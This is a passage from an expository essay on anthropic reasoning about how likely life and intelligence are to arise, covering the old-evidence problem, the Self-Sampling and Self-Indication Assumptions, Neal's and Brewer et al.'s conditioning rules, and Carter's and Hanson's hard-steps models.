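Philosophers disagree about the remedy. Daniel Garber and others proposed that confidence in a theory rises in such cases when we discover that it implies the already known fact. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects that approach and thinks ordinary Bayesian methods are enough. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes the whole problem to an elementary error by Glymour. In practice, the usual remedy is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who did not yet have it.

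Whitmire uses the example of a coin that has landed heads three times. Before the tosses, the probability of three heads was 1/8 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed one. It would be silly to treat both probabilities as 1 just because the heads have already happened. If the two kinds of coin were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the coin is fair is now 1/9.

He then considers whether his parents were using contraception when he was conceived. On his figures, the chance of conception was about 0.85 a year without contraception and 0.01 a year with it. With equal priors, the probability that they used none, given that he was conceived, is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.01), or about 0.99. This calculation uses the chances as they stood before he was conceived. If he instead took his existence as given, it would not be evidence either way. He argues that we should likewise use the likelihoods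 for life on Earth as they stood before life began.

### Fast or slow

To estimate how easily life arises, *The Abiogenesis Timescale* compares the typical waiting time for life to start on an Earth-like planet, which depends mostly on chemistry, with the habitable window T, which depends mostly on the star. Because the two times involve different physics, Whitmire sees no reason for them to be within even a factor of ten of each other. Abiogenesis should therefore be either fast, with a waiting time much shorter than T, or slow, with one much longer.

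If it is fast, life on any given Earth-like planet is nearly certain. If the waiting time is more than ten times T, the chance of life is below 1 − e^(−1/10), which is a little under 1/10. The likelihood ratio in favour of "fast" is then more than 10, and with equal priors

P(fast | life on Earth) > 1 / (1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.91

On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, a ratio like this counts as strong evidence. The earlier paper reached an even more confident conclusion, but through a mistake that the later one corrects. It used the comparison of timescales to set the priors, giving "fast" a prior close to 1, which determined the answer almost entirely before the calculation took life on Earth into account.

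Whitmire tests the claim that independent timescales rarely coincide on the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, which depend on nuclear forces. He compares them with three periods that have nothing to do with radioactivity:

| Period | Share of half-lives within a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| Earth's orbit (1 year) | 1.3% |
| Rotation of the first pulsar discovered (1.3 seconds) | 6% |
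| The Sun's orbit around the galaxy (230 million years) | 0.5% |

The average is 2.6%, so he puts the accuracy of the rule at about 97%. This supports the rule reasonably well when one of the timescales could lie almost anywhere across a huge range, as half-lives do. Nobody knows whether the waiting time for life has a comparable range. Either way, the test only helps to exclude waiting times similar to T. It doesn't indicate whether abiogenesis is fast or slow, so the case for "fast" depends entirely on the claim that life on Earth was improbable if abiogenesis is slow.

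A factor of ten is very small compared with the calculated odds against life. If an active RNA needs 40 nucleotides, Totani's formula implies that one origin of life takes about 10^39 stars. By Whitmire's method, life on Earth would count against that hypothesis by a factor of around 10^39, and no plausible discovery in chemistry could outweigh that evidence.

### Whose existence?

Whitmire is right that we shouldn't set a likelihood to 1 merely because we know the result. But Carter did so for another reason, which is that any observers must find life on their own planet. Someone reasoning before life began could have predicted this, just as the farmer can say before looking in the trap that any animal in it will be a mouse. Nobody can say before tossing a coin that it will land heads three times. So taking the likelihoods before the event doesn't remove the selection effect.

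The problem of old evidence also leaves open which event we should consider. If abiogenesis is slow, the probability before life began that Earth would have life was less than 1/10, but the probability that at least one of N similar planets would have life could still have been close to 1. Both are probabilities from before the event, so the problem of old evidence gives no reason to prefer the one for Earth, which Whitmire has to use to get a ratio above 10.

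His reason is that the lifeless Earth was a typical member of its reference class, lifeless Earth-like planets, so what holds for Earth should hold for the rest. Cowie tells a story that applies here, although he uses it against arguments from how early life began. A surveyor who wants to know how easy it is to win the lottery knocks on a hundred doors on Millionaire's Row and finds a winner behind every one. She concludes that winning is easy, forgetting that nobody could afford to live there without winning. These people were all typical ticket-holders before the draw, but they are still a useless sample because she found them through their winnings.

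The conception analogy gives a sensible answer because couples who don't use contraception conceive far more children than couples who do. If 10,000 couples use contraception for a year and 10,000 don't, then on Whitmire's figures the first group will conceive 100 children and the second 8,500. About 99% of the children will have parents who didn't use contraception, so children who follow his reasoning will usually be right.

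But these children live in a world with both kinds of couple, and are asking which kind their parents were. The question about life is whether abiogenesis is fast on Earth-like planets in general or slow on all of them. The equivalent child would know only that either every couple in the world uses contraception or none does. If there were 10,000 couples, they would have 100 children if all of them used contraception and 8,500 if none did. All the children could do the same calculation, and in the world with contraception all of them would get it wrong. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* ends with a similar version of the analogy, in which the hypothesis is that human conception is easy in general. This version gives the same 0.91, but the head count that made the original answer convincing no longer supports it.

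The mixed world has a counterpart in astronomy. If the chemistry is favourable on some Earth-like planets and hopeless on others, Earth is probably one of the favourable ones, because most life will be on those. This is compatible with Carter's argument, and it leaves open whether favourable planets make up half of the total or one in a trillion.

The child could reply that her evidence is that she herself exists, not just that some children do. She could add that she was more likely to be among 8,500 children than among 100, which brings back the ratio of 85. Cowie thinks the existence of particular people is the wrong focus, since those who hope to find alien life want to know how probable life was, not how probable you and I were. Others count a particular person's existence as evidence, and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) makes this a general rule.

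### From one success to many trials

Could life on Earth be evidence for the enormous N that Koonin and Totani rely on? Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for universes rather than planets. Life seems to require physical constants, such as the strength of gravity, to fall within narrow ranges, and some physicists suggest that there are many universes with different constants. Hacking objected that inferring many universes from this one's suitability for life can commit the inverse gambler's fallacy, in which a gambler walks in on a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls.

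Bradley thinks the inference depends entirely on how the observer learned of the result. He imagines an urn that contains one ball if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A separate toss for each ball decides whether it is big or small. A small ball then comes out through a hole in the urn. If only small balls fit through the hole, the probability of seeing one was 1/2 with one ball in the urn and 3/4 with two, so the probability that there were two balls rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If any ball could fit, the probability of seeing a small one was 1/2 either way, so its size is no evidence of how many balls there were.

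Universes, he argues, come to our attention through the small hole, because we can only observe one that permits life. Suppose there is either one universe or two, with equal priors, and each has a chance b of suitable constants. Given that at least one is suitable, the probability that there is only one is

1 / (3 − b)

If b is tiny, this is about 1/3, which means a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of two universes. In general, the likelihood ratio for many universes over one is roughly the number of universes, as long as that number is well below 1/b.

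Roger White objects that this ignores information. We know that this universe is suitable for life, not merely that some universe is, and the existence of other universes doesn't make it any more likely that this one would be. *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) illustrates the objection with Jane, who learns that her mother's fertility doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg, and went ahead only because five sixes came up. Jane would not exist otherwise, but she would still be wrong to infer that many doctors are rolling dice, because their rolls had no effect on her own doctor's.

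Several stories about sleepers separate the possibilities. In all of them, someone rolls two dice either once or a million times:

- In P. J. McGrath's story, you take a nap and ask a friend to wake you only if a double six comes up. Being woken favours a million rolls by a factor of about 36, for the same reason that a double six is evidence of many rolls to the gambler who has to wait outside the door.
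- In White's version, each sleeper has her own partner, who rolls once and wakes her only for a double six. Your partner wakes you. The chance of this was 1 in 36 however many other pairs there were, so you learn nothing about their number.
- In a version that Bradley adds, each of a million people is matched with one possible roll. The experimenters bring people to the laboratory only if their roll is going to take place, and wake them if it is a double six. Here the double six is irrelevant, but the fact that they brought you in at all favours a million rolls by a factor of a million.

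White thinks our situation is like that of the sleepers with partners, because we have no reason to think we would have existed if some other universe had been suitable instead. Bradley replies that it is enough that we could have. If our existence requires a planet with water and a species with a certain history, another universe might have supplied them. He uses his laboratory story to argue that the inference is stronger if we could have existed only in this universe, because this particular universe was more likely to exist if there are many universes.

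However, the comparison with the laboratory is questionable. The million people in the laboratory are real, and each could have stayed at home. It is much less clear that actual people or universes are drawn from a pool of possible ones.

We can apply this reasoning to planets. The table gives likelihood ratios for three descriptions of what we know. One column compares easy abiogenesis (p = 1/10) with hard abiogenesis (p = 1/1,000), assuming there are 10,000 planets. The other column compares 10,000 planets with 10, assuming abiogenesis is hard.

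| What we know | Its probability | Easy compared with hard | 10,000 planets compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planet chosen beforehand has life | p | 100 | 1 |
| At least one planet has life | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 1.00005 | about 100 |
| A particular observer exists, who could have arisen on any planet with life | proportional to pN | 100 | 1,000 |

Whitmire's argument for easy abiogenesis and White's objection to many universes both rely on the description in the top row. Under that description, life on Earth is evidence that life arises easily, but not that there are many planets. Under the middle description, it is evidence that there are many planets, but not that life arises easily, at least once there are enough planets to make life likely somewhere on both hypotheses. Carter's conclusion depends on the middle description, as does the claim that a vast universe explains why we are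 here despite a tiny p. Totani bases the vast universe on the theory of inflation, so he needn't infer its size from life on Earth. White could still object that the other planets don't make life more likely on this one.

The top row is hard to defend for Earth, since nobody picked Earth before knowing it had life. The choice between the other two rows depends on whether my existence is stronger evidence than the fact that someone exists, and neither chemistry nor astronomy can settle that question.

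## Rules for reasoning from being an observer

Philosophers who want to settle how much a person's own existence shows mostly rely on one of two general rules. Shulman and Bostrom state them roughly as follows:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA): given that you exist, and other things being equal, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

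The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. SSA doesn't require that you were actually selected at random or that you know little about yourself. Bostrom points out that a ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random sample after someone sees that it is number 7. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA, so "SIA" often refers to both together.

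### Ten people or a thousand

The two rules give different answers in a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has their own numbered room. Everyone is told the set-up, and you then find that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Suppose you follow SSA, and your reference class is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Therefore

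P(heads | first ten rooms) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

Under SIA, you first weight each outcome by the number of people it produces, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn your room | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
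| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

A shortcut for applying SIA is to multiply the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of people there whose situation you couldn't tell from your own, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Ten people are in the first ten rooms whichever way the coin landed, so the odds stay even.

### Easy and hard intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom compare an easy hypothesis, on which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, with a hard one, on which it evolves on one in 10^1000 of them. If you follow the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. In a large enough universe, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, as Carter concluded.

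Under SSA, you can still learn from features of Earth that observers didn't need. Suppose you initially give equal probability to two hypotheses, that echolocation exists on 1% of the planets with observers and that it exists on 100% of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

SIA instead strongly favours the easy hypothesis. In a universe of a given size, that hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by that factor, which outweighs any realistic evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if biology favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who follows SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

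### What holds SIA back

The factor of 10^1000 is an upper limit, because SIA favours observers in our situation, not observers in general. Our planet took 4.5 billion years to produce us. If intelligence typically evolved within 100 million years, there would be plenty of civilisations, but hardly any would have arisen as late as ours. In a simple model where intelligence arises at a constant rate λ, the number of planets where it first appears at time t is proportional to λe^(−λt), which is greatest when λ = 1/t. SIA would then favour a typical wait of about 4.5 billion years.

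We also see no aliens. If intelligent species were common, one of them might have settled Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, models this trade-off. Let p stand for how readily intelligent species arise, f for the chance that such a species spreads or signals widely enough to interfere with others, and V for the amount of space and time from which it could have reached us. The expected number of species that interfere with us is fpV, so the chance that none does is about e^(−fpV). The probability that someone in our position exists is then proportional to

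p × e^(−fpV)

This rises with p at first, peaks at p = 1/(fV), and then falls.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models technology that spreads by itself, such as self-copying probes, and leaves no room for new observers like us. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and has ever been launched from even one star in 10^16, it should have filled more than 99.9% of the universe by now. Putting these figures into Neal's formula, and assuming that every civilisation launches such probes, suggests a peak at about one civilisation per 10^17 stars.

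That still leaves the large majority of living planets without intelligence, but it makes intelligence some 980 orders of magnitude easier to produce than the hard hypothesis does. SIA also favours explanations in which f is small, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or civilisations destroy themselves first. Someone who initially gave such explanations only a 0.1% chance would, after applying SIA, strongly prefer them to the idea that intelligence is rare. Neal finds this somewhat disturbing, because many of the things that would make f small would also be bad for humans.

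Finally, SIA makes it harder to trust that the galaxy we see is real and empty. If advanced civilisations can run conscious simulations, simulated people with our experiences could vastly outnumber people on real planets. SIA turns even a small initial suspicion that we are simulated into near certainty. It then favours intelligence evolving often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources available for computing, but gives little further support to higher rates, which would add few observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not with anything like one in 10^1000, and so supports the evolutionary argument for AI.

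### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom thinks the strength of SIA's conclusions counts against it. He imagines that physicists in 2100 have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two equally plausible ones. Both describe a finite universe, but the first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. If one theory implied infinitely many observers, SIA would make it certain given any nonzero prior probability.

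Bostrom argues that SIA goes wrong by treating you as drawn from all possible observers, when you could only have been drawn from the actual ones. If a messenger picked a possible person and then checked whether that person existed, finding that they did would be evidence for a populous universe. But you could never have found that you don't exist. The same difference separates the run the chemist picked in advance from the run we heard about because it succeeded.

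Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, replies that your existence is like the messenger's yes. If you thought of one particular possible blueberry and then learned that it existed somewhere, that would be evidence that there are many blueberries. Similarly, you would learn that you exist wherever you existed. This shows that SIA is coherent, but someone who shares Bostrom's view will deny that anyone picked you out beforehand.

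Adelstein also observes that nobody should be completely sure of SIA, so the experiment's result still matters. Someone who is 90% confident in SIA, and would think the theories equally likely if it were false, gives the smaller universe about a 5% chance. If the experiment then favours the smaller universe by 1,000 to 1, that chance rises to about 98%.

SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people, just like us, once lived on Earth. A philosopher who follows SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because if it were right, we would be surprisingly late members of our reference class.

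Neal's reply is more useful for questions about life, because it separates cases where theories disagree about the size of the universe from cases where they disagree about how densely observers fill it. His example of the second kind is the astronomer L. S. Marochnik's theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. The rival theory is that such planets form everywhere. If the narrow region contains one star in a hundred, and nobody yet knows whether the Sun is in it, SIA favours the rival by 100 to 1.

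To check this, Neal imagines that every star also has a dozen intelligent beings living in its atmosphere. Those in the Sun notice that it has an inhabited planet, which was 100 times as likely if such planets form everywhere, so they too favour the rival by 100 to 1. It would be odd for us to disagree with them, because they have the same information as we do. But we would disagree if we followed SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers, because our own existence would leave the odds even.

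A follower of SSA can restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one reference class. But the answer then depends on the number of beings per star, which seems irrelevant. Everyone agrees on even odds if there are a dozen beings per star, and on 100 to 1 against Marochnik if there are trillions.

Neal offers no similar support for SIA when the theories differ in the size of the universe, and thinks our prior probabilities for such theories are too arbitrary to settle the matter. How hard it is to produce life or intelligence is a question about density, so SIA is better supported here than in Bostrom's story.

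Infinity remains a problem, though, because SIA favours an infinite universe over any finite one, and an infinite universe has infinitely many observers like us whether intelligence is easy or hard to produce. The ratio of 10^1000 then has no clear meaning without a rule for comparing infinite populations. Adelstein accepts an even larger population, arguing that SIA gives strong reason to think every possible person exists. He acknowledges that SIA would then make no prediction about where those people are.

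### Who belongs in the reference class?

The main complaint about SSA is that its answers depend on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose. In God's Coin Toss, if your reference class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the chance of heads stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 100/101. Bostrom's partial answer is that if you can't tell which of several observers you are, you have to include all of them, because leaving one out would rule out a possibility without any reason. Beyond that, he compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal objects that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world, so the choice of class shouldn't affect what anyone believes about the facts.

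SIA avoids this difficulty, as Neal shows with a short calculation. Let C be the number of observers in your reference class on some hypothesis, and D the number who have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the prior probability of the hypothesis by C, and SSA multiplies it by D/C:

C × (D/C) = D

The size of the class cancels, provided that it includes everyone who could have had your evidence.

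Without SIA, SSA's conclusions depend heavily on the reference class. If the class includes all past and future humans, SSA leads to the doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human, which would be surprisingly early if there were going to be hundreds of trillions, so you should expect humanity to end sooner than you otherwise would.

Adelstein tries to show how strange this is by imagining a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. Suppose humanity will have a thousand times as many members in total if the device doesn't go off. The odds of a 47 are normally 1 to 49, but under SSA they become 1,000 to 49, a probability of about 95%, even though nobody has drawn the number yet.

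One could avoid this by leaving future people out of the reference class. Adelstein thinks this is parochial and ignores real evidence. He imagines an Adam who doesn't yet know that he is the first human, and who considers it equally likely that the first human will have billions of descendants or none. A voice then tells Adam that he is the first. He was certain to be first if there is only ever one human, and very unlikely to be first if there are billions. Unless he already favoured the larger population, as SIA recommends, he now has to conclude that he will almost certainly have no children.

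Bostrom accepts results like this one because he thinks probabilistic reasoning will always mislead some people in unusual circumstances. This explains how Adam could be reasonable and still be wrong. But Adelstein objects that Adam's confidence seems unreasonable whether or not he turns out to be wrong, and Bostrom's reply doesn't fully answer this objection.

### Conditioning on every memory

Neal would replace both assumptions with Full Non-Indexical Conditioning, which uses everything you remember as evidence, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". It leaves out the "indexical" information that this someone is you.

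He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. You are one of the subjects, and you toss a coin three times, getting heads, tails, tails. If you treat your evidence as "some subject got heads, tails, tails", the experiment is only about seven times as likely to have 20 subjects as to have one. This seems wrong, because you were 20 times as likely to take part in an experiment with 20 subjects.

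The mistake is to leave out the rest of what you know. The subject who got this result also has your hair colour, went to a school like yours and shares your taste in food. If the chance that a given subject fits the whole description is a tiny number ε, the chance that one of n subjects does is close to nε. Your evidence therefore favours 20 subjects over one by a factor of about 20.

For life, suppose there are N suitable sites, such as habitable planets. Let θ be the chance that life arises at a site, φ the chance that life there leads to observers, and ε the tiny chance that a site with observers produces someone with exactly your memories. The probability that such a person exists somewhere is

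1 − (1 − θφε)^N ≈ Nθφε

This is proportional to the expected number of observers, so Neal's rule usually agrees with SIA. The two rules differ once the universe is so large that someone else probably has your exact memories. Neal estimates that there are at least 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories, so the universe would have to be extraordinarily large. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories exists whatever else is true, so under Neal's rule no observation is evidence for anything. He suggests ignoring infinity for now, which is awkward because he thinks most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe.

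Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think the rule goes wrong even in finite cases. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She starts with priors for θ and φ that give equal weight to every factor of ten. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They see this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

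### A floor of one over N

Their remedy is Full Indexical Conditioning, which they also apply to the date of life's origin. Alice's evidence is now that she exists and that she is the one selected from all observers. Neal had mentioned this option but set it aside because it seemed to need a mystical "essence" that makes each person who they are. Brewer and colleagues reply that selection is only a way of expressing ignorance. They imagine a professor who writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories, without knowing which of the universe's observers will use it.

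Suppose first that we know the total number of observers, M. Each has a tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, so the chance that she exists is εM. (Here ε is the chance per observer.) If she exists, the chance that she is the one selected is 1/M. The product is

εM × 1/M = ε

as long as there is at least one observer, and zero if there are none. The number of observers has cancelled, so all that matters is whether there are any. The chance that at least one of the N sites has observers is 1 − (1 − θφ)^N, so averaging over the possible values of M gives

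P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)^N]

Since ε is the same on every hypothesis, it cancels in any comparison between them. The table compares this likelihood with the one from Neal's rule, scaled to equal 1 when every site has observers. It uses a million sites, as Brewer and colleagues do in their illustration.

| Chance of observers per site (θφ) | Full Indexical Conditioning | Full Non-Indexical Conditioning |
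|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.63 | 10^−6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.095 | 10^−7 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 10^−8 |

Under the indexical rule, existence is evidence against values of θφ, the chance per site, that are well below 1/N, but it hardly distinguishes between values above 1/N. This lower bound is soft, since the likelihood falls only by a factor of about ten for a value ten times below 1/N. Bostrom reached much the same position in 2002, but Brewer and colleagues derive it by starting from one particular person with all her memories.

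The floor is of little use without a value for N. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. If each had one suitable planet, the floor would be around 10^−22 and the one in 10^1000 hypothesis would be untenable. If the whole universe has 10^100 stars, as in Totani's example, the floor falls to 10^−100.

This rule also avoids the presumptuous philosopher's mistake. Both of the physicists' theories make it practically certain that somebody exists, so the philosopher has no reason to prefer the larger universe. But the rule still leads to the doomsday argument, because someone who knows her position in the human sequence is a smaller fraction of a larger total. Brewer and colleagues accept this, and compare people misled by the rule to statisticians who draw an unrepresentative sample. They see nothing mysterious in the fact that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing about population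 sizes might conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States.

### Does the choice of class matter?

The rule again requires a reference class, because an observer must be selected from some set. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wants to compare its population with that of the United States. If her class is the people of both countries, the likelihood is proportional to the Welsh share of their combined population. If she initially considers every share equally likely, her probability that Wales has the larger population rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

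She could instead use a larger class, the United Kingdom and North America together. The Welsh share of this class is smaller. It equals the Welsh share of the original two countries multiplied by those countries' share of the larger class, which is also unknown. If she has no reason to link the two shares, her conclusion about Wales and the United States stays the same.

This works for countries, but it seems to fail for the abundance of life, where the extra proportion depends on φ. Suppose Alice's class is all living things, including microbes. Assume for simplicity that every planet with life has the same number of organisms, and every planet with observers has the same number of observers. The expected fraction of organisms that are observers is then proportional to φ. Extending the class to lifeless objects such as rocks, with equal numbers at every site, makes the fraction depend on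 θ as well.

| Reference class | Likelihood, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| Observers | 1 − (1 − θφ)^N |
| All living things | φ × [1 − (1 − θ)^N] |
| Living and lifeless things | θφ |

With 10,000 planets that all have life, the first class gives a likelihood ratio of 1.00005 between φ = 1/10 and φ = 1/1,000, while the second gives 100. For a fixed number of sites, the third class gives the same answer as Neal's rule, which the selection step was supposed to correct.

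Brewer and colleagues warn that a class too narrow for the question leads to wrong results. The question of how often life leads to observers also concerns planets without observers, so a class of only observers looks too small by their own test. They also say that one can reason in the same way from a particular rock, and that the class need not involve consciousness. This weakens a possible reply, that microbes don't belong in the class because they have no memories to enter into the professor's program. The floor of 1/N therefore depends on leaving microbes and rocks out of the class, and their argument about countries gives no reason to do so.

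## Hard steps: why the timing of successes conceals their difficulty

The rules for reasoning as an observer give different answers about what our existence shows, but we also know roughly when we appeared. Carter based a second argument on that date in his 1983 paper. Earth is nearly 5 billion years old, and he assumed the Sun would burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Intelligent life therefore took about half of the available time to evolve. It is odd that these two timescales differ by only a factor of about two, because one depends on biology and the other on nuclear reactions inside a star.

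Carter compared the Sun's life with the typical time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable for ever. This typical time could be:

- far shorter than the Sun's life, in which case we should have appeared much earlier than we did
- about as long as the Sun's life, which would be a coincidence between two unrelated quantities
- far longer, in which case most planets never produce observers, but any observers who do arise must do so before their star fails, and will often find that the two times are similar.

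He concluded that the typical time is probably far longer. If so, intelligent life is rare even on planets like Earth.

### What the date rules out

A simple calculation shows how much of this conclusion comes from the date. Suppose that intelligence depends on a single event with a constant rate λ, that the habitable window T is 5.5 billion years, and that the event happened after t = 4.4 billion years. Given that it happened within the window at all, the probability density for that date is

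λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

The table compares this with its value when the event is extremely slow.

| Typical time (1/λ) | Relative likelihood of our date |
|---|---|
| 0.55 billion years | 0.003 |
| 5.5 billion years | 0.71 |
| 55 billion years | 0.97 |
| 5.5 trillion years | practically 1 |
| 10^1000 years | 1 |

The date is strong evidence, by a factor of about 300, against a typical time of a tenth of the window. But it favours a typical time of 10^1000 years over one of 5.5 billion years by a factor of only 1.4, so Carter's preference for "far longer" over "about as long" depends almost entirely on the prior.

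Suppose the prior on the typical time gives equal weight to every factor of ten. If it stops at 100 times the window, the probability that the typical time is more than ten times the window is about 45%. If it extends to a hundred billion times the window, the probability is about 90%. Carter's argument therefore depends on a prior that gives substantial weight to extremely long times. Someone with good biological reasons to rule out such times could accept the coincidence instead.

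The two timescales may also be less independent than Carter assumed. Complex life on land needs protection from ultraviolet light, and Livio has suggested that it had to wait for an ozone layer, whose formation depends partly on the star. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a link would undermine Carter's original argument, but reply that any alternative must also explain why several earlier transitions took so long, which a late wait for ozone would not do.

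### Why hard steps take the same time on average

Carter also proposed a model in which intelligence requires several hard steps in succession, each with an expected waiting time much longer than the habitable window. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) compares such a step to throwing a die until two sixes come up in a row. This takes 42 throws on average, so it's easy if there is time for hundreds of throws but hard if there is time for only a dozen.

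Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, and that step i has a constant rate λ_i once the previous step is complete. Because the rates are so low, a step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window after it becomes possible. Every possible set of waiting times t_1, t_2, …, t_n therefore has practically the same probability density, which is the product of the rates. To get the chance of finishing by time t, we multiply this density by the volume of all the sets of waiting times that add up to less than t. That volume is t^n/n!, so

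P(finished by t) ≈ λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_n × t^n / n!

With four hard steps, for example, doubling the time available makes success 16 times as likely. Observers exist only where evolution finished within the window, so we divide by the same expression with T in place of t. The rates cancel:

P(finished by t | finished by T) = (t/T)^n

The same reasoning gives the spacing of the steps. The n waiting times and the time left at the end make up n + 1 stretches that add up to T. Every way of dividing the window is equally probable, so each stretch averages T/(n + 1), as it would if n darts were thrown at random at a line of length T. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, pointed out that the time remaining for life on Earth should therefore follow the same distribution as the gaps between the steps.

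Consider two universes in which intelligence requires four hard steps. In the first, each step takes 55 billion years on average, and about one planet in 260,000 completes all four within 5.5 billion years. In the second, each step takes 5.5 trillion years on average, and about one planet in 24 trillion succeeds in the same time. On the successful planets in both universes, the steps come about 1.1 billion years apart on average, with about 1.1 billion years left at the end. Observers in the second universe therefore couldn't tell from their fossils that success was about 90 million times less likely there than in the first.

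*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. The table gives the average times in hours.

| Lock | Usual time to open | Time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
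| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the easy locks take nearly their usual time, but the four-dial and five-dial locks take equally long, even though the five-dial lock is ten times as hard. Replacing the five-dial lock with a ten-dial one would make success about 100,000 times rarer but leave the times in the last column almost unchanged.

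In this model, the timing of successes limits how many hard steps there could have been, but it gives almost no information about how hard each one was, because once a step is hard, its duration no longer depends on its difficulty. A step that took much less than T/(n + 1) was probably easy, like the first two locks.

Cancer researchers had introduced the same model in 1953, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out. In their version, a cell becomes cancerous only after several unlikely mutations, so the risk of cancer should rise as a power of age. Researchers have confirmed this pattern and sometimes use it to infer the number of mutations. Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, notes that cancer provides many examples, whereas we have only one inhabited planet. Doctors can also count the people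 who never develop cancer, so they can work out how improbable the whole sequence is, which astronomers can't learn from Earth alone.

### How many hard steps were there?

If the window is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, setting T/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 billion gives n = 4 hard steps. But the estimate is very loose, because the gaps vary by almost as much as their average length. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets (0.8^7) would still finish at least as early as Earth did.

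| Hard steps (n) | Average time left (billion years) | Share of successes as early as ours | Likelihood of our date, relative to n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% | 0.14 |

The date of our arrival favours four steps over one, or over twelve, by a factor of only about two.

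Estimates of the number of hard steps have changed mainly because scientists revised the length of the window. In 1983, Carter expected Earth to stay habitable until the Sun ran out of hydrogen, so he concluded that there was at least one hard step but probably no more than two. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. So in 2007, Carter assumed a window of about 6 billion years and raised his estimate to four to eight. He thought five steps fitted the fossil record best, or six if life began on Mars. Watson (2008) derived the probability distribution for the date of each step and put the number below about ten, with a best guess of four.

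Waltham calculates that the date of intelligence alone is compatible with 1 to 16 steps at the 95% level. Treating the origin of life as the first hard step, and adding a date for it, narrows this to 1 to 12, with the best fit between 3 and 6. The range is sensitive to the dates. If Earth has another 1.5 billion years and the earliest secure evidence of life is only 1.9 billion years old, the range shrinks to 2 to 4.

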